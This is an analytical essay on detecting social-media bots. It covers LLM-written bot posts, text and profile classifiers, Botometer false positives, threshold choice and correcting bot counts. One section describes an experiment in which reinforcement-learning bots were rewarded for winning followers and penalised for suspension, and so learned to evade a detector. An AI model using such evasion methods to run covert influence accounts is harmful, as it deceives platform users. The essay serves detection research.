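It is unknown whether TRACE-Bot can detect bots from operators or simulations other than those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the training and test data contained bots from the same operator or simulation. They could easily have trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on the other, but they did not. They acknowledge that the detector needs further testing on other types of bot.

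#### The profile alone is enough

One reason for caution is that the detector did not need the sequence of actions or the search for machine-written posts to perform well. When Wang and colleagues retrained it on profile data alone, it was 98.5% accurate on fox8-23, the same as the full version, and 99.0% accurate on BotSim-24, better than the full version.

TRACE-Bot may be separating bots from people in fox8-23 partly by when their profiles were collected. Its profile data include each account's time zone and language settings, which Twitter had stopped supplying by 2020. Researchers collected at least some of the human profiles before Twitter stopped, and all the fox8 profiles after. If those fields are filled in for many of the people and blank for all the bots, they could be used to tell the two groups apart without detecting any sign of automation. Retraining TRACE-Bot without the fields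 would show how much its accuracy depends on them.

On BotSim-24, a random forest using profile and activity data reached only 76%, while TRACE-Bot reached 99% from the profile. The random forest used ten numbers, whereas TRACE-Bot's input also included text such as names and biographies. GPT-4o-mini had generated this text for the bots, so TRACE-Bot may have learned how that one model makes up Reddit users. That would distinguish these bots from people, but it might not help detect bots whose operator used a different model or stolen profiles.

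The paper also lists 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots in BotSim-24, nearly the reverse of the original figures. If the labels themselves were swapped, the accuracy would still be right, but the precision and recall would be for detecting humans, not bots.

### Unlike people, and unlike older bots

Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, compared simulated accounts with real ones feature by feature. They used GPT-4.1-mini to generate 77,037 tweets by 45,745 accounts about an invented song contest. Their figures for real bots and people came from an earlier analysis of about 200 million users.

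| Average per post | Simulated accounts | Real bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Second-person pronouns | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Swear words | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

On all of these measures, real bots are close to people, and the simulated accounts are far from both. So ordinary bots do resemble people on these features, as Cresci described, at least on average, but using a language model made the simulated accounts resemble people less.

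The accounts were still hard to detect despite these differences. Tiny-BotBuster, a random forest classifier, gave them an average bot score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A spread that large is possible only if most scores are near 0 or 1, so the classifier probably scored well over half of the accounts as clearly human. It missed them because it had learned how older bots differ from people, and these accounts differed in other ways.

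I would not generalise far from these figures. Ng and Carley used one model with simple instructions, at a setting that minimises variation. Some of their results are also hard to believe. The simulated posts averaged 0.003 positive words each, or fewer than one per 300 posts, although many of the accounts were supposed to be fans of a singer. More detailed instructions moved the measures closer to those of real accounts, but swearing and positive language stayed well below the levels in real accounts.

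### From single posts to whole accounts

An account's writing may reveal that it is a bot even if its profile and activity look ordinary, but most programs for recognising machine-written text need passages longer than a social media post. According to Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, OpenAI withdrew the classifier that Yang and Menczer had used, because it was unreliable.

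Trokhymovych and colleagues thought the training data was part of the problem. Existing datasets mostly contain posts that a language model had rephrased or written from general instructions, whereas a malicious operator might imitate a particular kind of user in a particular discussion. The team therefore took 73,521 real messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. For each message, they had a language model predict what the user would say at that point in the conversation, based on a description of the user and, in half of the conditions, examples of their earlier discussions.

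This design avoids one weakness of fox8-23. The real and artificial messages reply to the same posts, so a classifier cannot separate them by topic or date.

The team trained several classifiers on these pairs and tested them on users left out of training, then on fox8-23, which none of the detectors had trained on. To score a whole account, they averaged the scores of all its messages. The table shows the AUC.

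| Detector | Single messages, new data | Single messages, fox8-23 | Whole accounts, fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No training on labelled text** | | | |
| FastDetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| GECScore | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| **Trained on other collections** | | | |
| Classifier trained on MultiSocial | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| **Trained on imitations of real users** | | | |
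| Classifier using linguistic features | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuned mBERT | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

OSM-Det had an AUC of 0.999 on text similar to its training data but did barely better than chance on the imitations. Training on the imitations raised the best AUC on fox8-23 from 0.62 to 0.72 for single messages and from 0.86 to 0.99 for whole accounts.

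#### Why averaging helps so much

An AUC of 0.72 is poor for judging a single post. But a small difference that recurs in every post adds up. Suppose the scores of bots' posts and people's posts follow bell curves of the same width. The AUC then depends only on *d*, the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations:

AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.72 corresponds to a gap of about 0.82 standard deviations. Averaging 20 independent posts per account would shrink chance variation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, so the gap would grow to 3.7 and the AUC for accounts would be 0.995.

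Trokhymovych and colleagues measured about 0.97 with 20 messages per account. The shortfall makes sense because one person's posts are not independent. Someone who always writes in a polished, impersonal style will get high scores on every post, so averaging more posts will not correct the mistake. The method also has little text to score when an account mostly retweets or has posted only a few times.

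The single-message figures for fox8-23 may also be too low, because Yang and Menczer could not guarantee that ChatGPT had written all of the bots' tweets. If a detector correctly recognised that a fox8 bot's tweet was scripted or written by a human, its answer would be counted as an error.

#### How far does the result carry?

This is the best evidence that a text detector can recognise an unfamiliar botnet. But all 1,140 accounts belong to one botnet, with one purpose and apparently one language model, so detecting them does not count as 1,140 separate successes. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that fox8 predates current models and that its bots had revealed themselves, and warn that detectors may do much worse on today's bots.

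Their own data support the same conclusion. Messages from a model with 235 billion parameters were harder to recognise than those from one with eight billion, and giving the model examples of a user's earlier discussions made its imitations even harder to recognise. The best classifier's AUC still stayed above 0.95 in each of these conditions, but it was 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.73 for messages in Chinese.

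Better field data would help, but it is hard to find. Researchers found fox8 because its operator had not filtered out the refusals, and a more careful operator would leave no such trace. Companies that run language models can also look for misuse by their own users. Ng and Carley cite a June 2025 report on OpenAI's removal of covert operations tied to China and other countries. They also cite OpenAI's view that such accounts got little engagement. This evidence is incomplete too, because a company cannot observe operators who run an open model on their own computers.

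### Bots that learn to avoid a detector

Besides using language models to write, bots can learn how to behave through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment with such bots. The experiment tests adaptive behaviour rather than machine-written text, so it complements the studies of fox8.

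The experiment took place over five days on DartPost, a platform built for research. The organisers recruited 225 people in the United States, of whom 86 took an active part. They shared the platform with 80 bots in four campaigns, which promoted views on the government's response to COVID-19, a wealth tax, health insurance and genetically modified food. A program controlled when each campaign's bots posted, followed, liked or stayed inactive. It had been trained in a simulation that rewarded it for winning followers and changing opinions and penalised it when a detector suspended its accounts.

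Every day, participants reported accounts they suspected of being bots, and they were never told whether they were right. La Gatta and colleagues pooled the reports, giving more weight to participants who had been more accurate, and compared the result with detectors trained on older datasets and with language models that judged accounts from a few examples.

The table shows how often each judge labelled the bots and the people as bots, as calculated from the published precision and recall. The figures are consistent with a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants (76 of those participants for the automated detectors), rather than all 305 accounts on the platform.

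| Judge | Bots labelled "bot" | People labelled "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, weighted reports | 51% | 23% |
| Participants, at least one report | 53% | 36% |
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 60% | 49% |
| Language model Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 51% |
| Random forest, trained on TwiBot-20 | 65% | 71% |
| Language model Mistral 24B | 95% | 95% |
| Random forest, trained on the 2011 honeypot bots | 100% | 100% |

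Of these automated detectors, only BotBuster flagged bots more often than it flagged people, and the difference was small. The participants did better, although they missed half the bots.

The comparison favours the participants in two ways. Each person's weight came from their accuracy on the same accounts, which a platform would know only if it had checked that person's earlier reports. The bots had also trained against a random forest with the same design as the one in the table, but not against human judges. The random forest's failure therefore shows that the bots learned to evade the kind of detector they trained against. It doesn't establish that they would evade other kinds, although most of the other detectors in this test also did badly.

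People did not improve over the five days. They made only five reports on the first day, all wrong, and their performance was flat from the second day on. A single report was little evidence that an account was a bot. About 47% of the accounts reported once were bots, close to the 48% among all active accounts. Six of the seven accounts reported four times were bots.

#### Combining people and programs

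La Gatta and colleagues then retrained the detectors on some of the accounts from the experiment and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose to 72% for the random forest and 68% for Llama. A weighted combination of the detectors reached 77.7%, and adding the participants' reports raised this to 79.5%.

In a test of about 160 accounts, adding human reports improved the results by roughly three accounts. Most of the total gain came from retraining. As usual, retraining requires labelled accounts from the campaign, and the researchers acknowledge that none exist when a campaign begins.

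The paper's headline result for combining people and programs is an F-measure of 0.801, from a voting method with a precision of 0.741 and a recall of 0.746. That F-measure is impossible, because an F-measure cannot exceed both precision and recall, even when all three are averages over several tests. The correct value can be at most about 0.74, which is lower than the 0.749 for the retrained Llama alone. The weighted combination with human reports has an F-measure of 0.761, which is consistent with its precision and recall.

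The researchers also found that people and detectors agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and concluded that the two complement each other by finding different bots. But detectors that are close to guessing would also agree with people about as often as chance predicts, so low agreement is weak evidence that either people or detectors have a special skill.

Retraining detectors on the accounts that participants reported looks promising. When La Gatta and colleagues did this day by day, the F-measure sometimes rose by as much as 20% relative to a detector that wasn't retrained. On other days it fell, so a platform would have to check the reports before relying on them.

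### Can people recognise a language model's posts?

The 2017 contributors, who recognised 24% of social spambots, judged whole accounts. Most recent tests of human judgement use posts or conversations instead, so their results can't be compared directly with that figure.

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit discussions on the same topic, one written by people and the other by a language model, and asked them to pick the human one. Participants were right 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better when GPT-4o had written the artificial discussion (66%) than when Llama 3 70B had (56%).

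Bouleimen and colleagues found that people were fooled in 39% of cases, more than the 30% often associated with passing the Turing test. That threshold is low here, since someone guessing at random would be fooled half the time. Participants did slightly better than chance against models given only a simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. The participants who did best mostly mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour.

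Single tweets are harder to classify. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants were right 61.2% of the time when judging whether a person or a model had written a tweet, and 53.9% of the time when the model had been fine-tuned for the task. People had written about 54% of the tweets in the second test, so calling every tweet human would have done just as well.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) tested whether people could recognise posts that a language model had revised, and allowed "don't know" as an answer. Participants labelled 43% of the revised posts and about 22% of the untouched ones as AI, so they noticed some difference but mostly assumed a person was writing. They were least successful, at 38.7%, on posts the model had simply been asked to refine.

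Detectors that work from text may mistake a person who has a language model polish every post for a bot. The person's account may get the same high average score as a fox8 bot because a model wrote the final wording, even though no software controls the account.

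## What do classification errors do to people and to counts of bots?

When bots are rare, a classifier that mislabels a few people in a hundred can still produce a list of "bots" that is mostly people. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) examined 121 accounts that a study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots and found that only five used any real automation.

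Errors also distort counts of bots. False alarms inflate a count and missed bots reduce it, so a published figure may be far too high or far too low. To correct it, researchers need the classifier's recall and specificity on the population they are studying, and they seldom know the recall.

### Every threshold misses bots or flags people

Any threshold misclassifies some accounts when the scores of bots and people overlap. In the data of Varol and colleagues, people's scores clustered around 0.1 and those of the old honeypot bots around 0.9, but the more recently annotated bots clustered around 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 would miss most of these bots, while one of 0.4 would catch many of them but also mislabel as a bot every person who scores above 0.4.

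As bots come to look more human, researchers respond by lowering the score at which they call an account a bot, which puts more real people at risk of being mislabelled. *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019) used a threshold of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.5, partly because bots had become more sophisticated and partly because Botometer's developers had recalibrated the scores. It labelled 21.1% of nearly a million accounts as bots.

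Other studies chose different thresholds. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) used 0.65 to avoid false alarms, but acknowledged that too strict a threshold would understate the influence of bots. Pew Research Center used 0.43 because it gave the highest accuracy, and explained that which error is worse depends on the purpose.

The choice of threshold can decide the result. When Gallwitz and Kreil scored the followers of German political parties, 67% counted as bots at a threshold of 0.5 and 52% at 0.76. *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, includes a case in which groups of accounts rank in opposite orders at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

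Researchers can repeat an analysis at many thresholds to check whether a finding depends on the threshold. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) used 16, from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's five-point scale. However, a bot that scores as low as a typical person is classified as human at all 16. The study also had no score for a third of its 96,836 accounts, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed.

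### Why most flagged accounts can be people

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are bots. The table applies BotOrNot's recall and specificity from the 2017 experiment to these accounts. For the Amazon bots, it uses both the published specificity and the probable correction.

| Values from the test with | Recall | Specificity | Bots flagged | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome bots | 0.208 | 0.918 | 1,040 | 7,790 | 12% |
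| Amazon bots, as published | 0.950 | 0.981 | 4,750 | 1,805 | 72% |
| Amazon bots, probable correction | 0.950 | 0.918 | 4,750 | 7,790 | 38% |

With the values for the Rome bots, the classifier flags more than seven people for every bot. In the last row it finds nearly all the bots, but most of the accounts it flags are still people, because there are 19 people for every bot. If half of the accounts were bots, as in many benchmarks, the same classifier would have a precision of 92%.

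### How often did Botometer flag people?

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer on accounts that a person could easily classify. They used the accounts of 516 German and 502 American politicians, 955 bots (most openly labelled as bots), and the surviving accounts that Varol and colleagues had annotated. They used a script to request every account's score daily for three months in 2019.

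The AUC was 0.85 overall. It was 0.93 for separating American politicians from the openly labelled, mostly English-language bots, but only 0.77 for separating German politicians from the same bots.

The researchers then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used, precision was 59% and recall was 20%. For the German politicians and the mostly English-language bots, precision was 24% and recall was 10%.

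The overall figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the people in this test, which is not an especially high false alarm rate. But the 15% share of bots came from the estimate by Varol and colleagues. If only 5% of the accounts had been bots, precision would have dropped from 59% to about 30%.

The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the openly labelled bots and 7% of the German politicians scored above 0.76 on some days and below it on others, so a study that scored the same accounts on another day would have produced a somewhat different list of bots.

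Gallwitz and Kreil ran simpler tests in May 2019 with a threshold of 0.5. Botometer labelled 12% of the Nobel laureates in their sample as bots, along with 18% of the Reuters journalists and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. It also labelled 36% of a set of known bots from *New Scientist* as human, along with 61% of those listed on Botwiki, a catalogue of creative bots. Disguise can hardly explain the Botwiki result, since most of those accounts openly identify themselves as bots.

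Changes to Botometer may be one reason why such tests disagree. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots in April 2018 and 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that Botometer's developers had added these accounts to the training data. A new version of Botometer had also appeared between the two tests. Either change might help explain why Botometer did so well on American politicians in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study.

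#### Checking the accounts that studies had counted

To find out how many accounts a particular study mislabelled, someone has to check those accounts, because tests on well-known people can't show this. Gallwitz and Kreil asked researchers for their lists of bots and obtained one, from the study of vaccine tweets. That study had scored 5.1 million accounts and counted 197,971 as bots.

They sampled every 1,500th account on the list, 132 in all, but 11 no longer existed. The remaining 121 included a paediatric nurse practitioner in New York, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had only retweeted an appeal that mentioned vaccinations and sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. None of the five automated accounts spread vaccine-critical material.

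If the sample is representative, the study counted about 190,000 people as bots. That is less than 4% of the accounts it scored, so Botometer's specificity was about 96%. The accounts the study counted as bots were almost all people because there were so few actual bots to find.

Gallwitz and Kreil repeated a study that had estimated the share of bots among German parties' followers at 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold 20 months later, they got 51.8%. They inspected 109 of the flagged accounts and found no bots. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, and others had been inactive for months or years.

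They concluded that the best guess for the number of bots among the followers was zero. That is too strong, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a share of up to about 2.7%, or some 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged accounts. They also didn't inspect accounts that Botometer had labelled human, where convincing bots would be.

Still, a low threshold harms the people wrongly put on such lists. A nurse who tweets about vaccines and is mistaken for a bot is counted as evidence of manipulation, and a platform that acted on the list would silence her. *Botometer 101* also notes that people have used bot scores to dismiss their opponents as bots.

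### How did Botometer's developers reply?

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, on the Botometer team, accepted that the tool made both kinds of error but argued that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had probably overestimated the false alarms. Media teams often manage politicians' accounts and schedule their posts, so some of the accounts counted as human might be partly automated.

Automation explains very few of these errors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whose accounts scored above 0.76 and found that one had linked her Facebook account so that her posts also appeared on Twitter. The other 26 showed no such automation, and most were inactive.

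Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also objected that the test left out suspended accounts, which could make both precision and recall look too low. The objection is reasonable in principle, because Twitter tends to suspend conspicuous bots. But in the set annotated by Varol and colleagues, about 15% of the bots and 16% of the humans were unavailable, so bots were no more likely to be missing than humans. Of the 935 openly labelled bots collected by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, only seven were missing.

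Another defence is that researchers misused the thresholds. *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges* (2023) warns against splitting accounts into bots and humans at an arbitrary score, since many accounts mix automatic and manual activity. The warning is sound, but counting bots still requires a threshold. Comparing whole distributions of scores doesn't avoid the problem either. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that groups with the same share of bots could have quite different distributions.

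#### Agreement and disagreement in 2025

The 2025 version of *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, by Cresci, Yang, Menczer and colleagues, accepts much of the criticism. It agrees that supervised detectors generalise poorly, that different thresholds can change the results, and that scores for the same account vary over time. It recommends that studies check labels by hand and publish the accounts along with their scores.

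It rejects the tests on public figures as unrepresentative and accuses Gallwitz and Kreil of changing their definition of a bot as they went along. For example, they counted as human both accounts that automatically posted news headlines and people who cross-posted through an app.

These objections weaken the result for Nobel laureates but have little effect on the two hand-checked samples, which came from accounts that Botometer had flagged in realistic studies. Among the 109 party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe one account that cross-posted from Facebook and Instagram and six that had tweeted through a game. Counting all seven as bots would raise precision from zero to 6%. In the vaccine sample, counting all 11 vanished accounts as bots would raise precision from 4% to 12%.

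Cresci and colleagues have a stronger case against Gallwitz and Kreil's claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". The two samples concern only one supervised classifier, and other methods have uncovered real campaigns. Gallwitz and Kreil wrote that they had not yet seen a credible example of a malicious social bot, but the Rome bots, which researchers found by comparing accounts, fit their description well.

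### Correcting a count

The share of accounts that a classifier labels as bots includes the bots it catches and the people it flags by mistake. If *p* is the true share of bots, then:

measured share = *p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

If a classifier labels 15% of accounts as bots, the true share is 0.068/0.126, or about 54%, with the values for the Rome bots. With the published values for the Amazon bots, it is 0.131/0.931, or 14%, and the probable correction to the specificity lowers that to 8%. Bots could therefore be a small minority or a majority of the accounts, given the same 15% result.

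If recall and specificity are known at a given threshold, the correction formula works without a prior guess about the share of bots. It therefore avoids a problem raised by Gallwitz and Kreil, who call counting bots with a classifier circular because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Their objection does apply to uncorrected counts.

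A weak classifier still gives a poor estimate. With the Rome values, the denominator is so small that an error of one percentage point in the measured share shifts the estimate by about eight points. If the measured share is lower than the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number of bots, a sign that the error rates do not apply to the population being measured.

#### Which recall belongs in the formula?

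The formula also requires recall on unfamiliar kinds of bot, which cross-validation doesn't measure. Testing on kinds of bot held out of training comes closer, but recall in the tests by Echeverría and colleagues ranged from under 1% to 98% depending on the kind of bot.

If half of the bots in a population belong to a familiar kind that a classifier detects with 95% recall, and half to an unfamiliar kind that it detects with 1% recall, overall recall is 48%. If specificity is 91.8% and the classifier labels 15% of accounts as bots, the true share is 17%. A researcher who used the 95% recall from cross-validation would estimate 8%. To choose the right recall, the researcher would have to know how common each kind of bot is, including kinds that nobody has discovered.

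Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend labeling a sample from the population itself instead, as does *Social Bots: Detection and Challenges*. The sample has to include accounts from both sides of the threshold. Say a classifier flags 10,000 of 100,000 accounts. Annotators check 200 flagged accounts and find 40 bots, then check 200 of the others and find two. The estimate is 2,000 bots among the flagged accounts and 900 among the rest, or 2.9% of the population, compared with the 10% that the classifier flagged.

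The number of missed bots is very uncertain. Finding two bots in 200 accounts is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so the classifier could have missed between 100 and 3,200 bots, and its recall could be between 38% and 95%. Checking thousands of accounts would narrow the range, but only if the annotators can recognise the bots. The contributors in the 2017 experiment recognised a quarter of the social spambots.

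### How many Twitter accounts were bots?

Varol and colleagues estimated that between 9% and 15% of active English-speaking Twitter accounts were bots. They scored about 14 million accounts that averaged at least one tweet a day, and counted those above a threshold as bots. The 15% estimate came from a model trained on recently annotated accounts, and the 9% estimate from one trained on the old honeypot data.

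On their extended dataset, they reported a false alarm rate of 15% and a recall of 89%. Putting these into the formula gives:

(0.15 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.89 + 0.85 − 1) = 0

By this calculation, false alarms alone could account for the whole 15%, and the lower estimate of 9% would correct to an impossible −8%.

Twitter could still have had bots. Varol and colleagues chose the accounts for annotation evenly across the range of scores, so the dataset contained a far larger share of ambiguous accounts than Twitter did. The false alarm rate was probably lower among ordinary users.

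They also reported accuracy weighted to match the real distribution of scores. The honeypot model, which produced the 9%, agreed with the annotators on 86% of accounts, so it was wrong about 14%. If every account it flagged was a person, the other 5 points of error are missed bots, and the true share of bots is 5%. If it flagged no people, all 14 points are missed bots, and the true share is 23%. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 5% to 23%, assuming that the annotators were right and that accuracy was the same at the threshold used for the count.

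Agreement with other studies adds only limited support to an estimate of bot prevalence, because false positives alone can produce similar figures. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* reports that published estimates of spam and false accounts range from about 9% to 21%, with an average of 12.5%. A classifier with a specificity of 87.5% would label 12.5% of accounts as bots on a platform with no bots.

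### When researchers remove the "bots"

Many social scientists use a classifier to remove bots from their data before studying people. If 5% of accounts are bots and the classifier has the error rates for the Rome bots, this would remove 8% of the people and reduce the share of bots only from 5% to 4.3%. Gallwitz and Kreil describe a study of opinions about vaccines in which Botometer flagged 68 of 675 accounts. The researchers checked the flagged accounts by hand and found only one that was automated, so without the check they would have discarded 67 people.

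Varol and colleagues found that their classifier tended to flag unusually active users and people who tweeted in several languages as bots. Removing flagged accounts can therefore change what the remaining "humans" look like, whereas removing people at random would only shrink the sample.

Errors also affect comparisons between bots and people. Suppose bots post 100 times a day and people post ten times. With the values for the Rome bots, the group labelled "bot" is 12% bots and averages about 21 posts. The group labelled "human" averages about 14, so a real difference of 90 posts appears as a difference of about seven. This assumes that the errors are unrelated to posting rate. If the classifier tends to flag active people, it can also create a difference that isn't there.

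*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study to remove bots. They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets by some three million users and found that false news travelled farther and faster than true news. To study human judgement, they first ran BotOrNot and, according to Digital Trends, removed accounts with more than a 50% chance of being bots.

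Their main result, that false news spread farther and faster than true news, held when they put the removed accounts back, used another detector, changed the threshold or dropped every chain that a supposed bot had started. People mislabelled as bots therefore can't explain the result. Bots that both detectors missed could in theory explain it, but only if they were numerous and strongly favoured false stories.

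Vosoughi and colleagues also concluded that bots spread true and false news about equally, and that people were therefore responsible for the difference in how the two spread. This conclusion depends much more on the accuracy of the bot labels. If most of the accounts flagged as bots were people, the flagged group would have behaved much like everyone else, even if the real bots in it had shared only false news.
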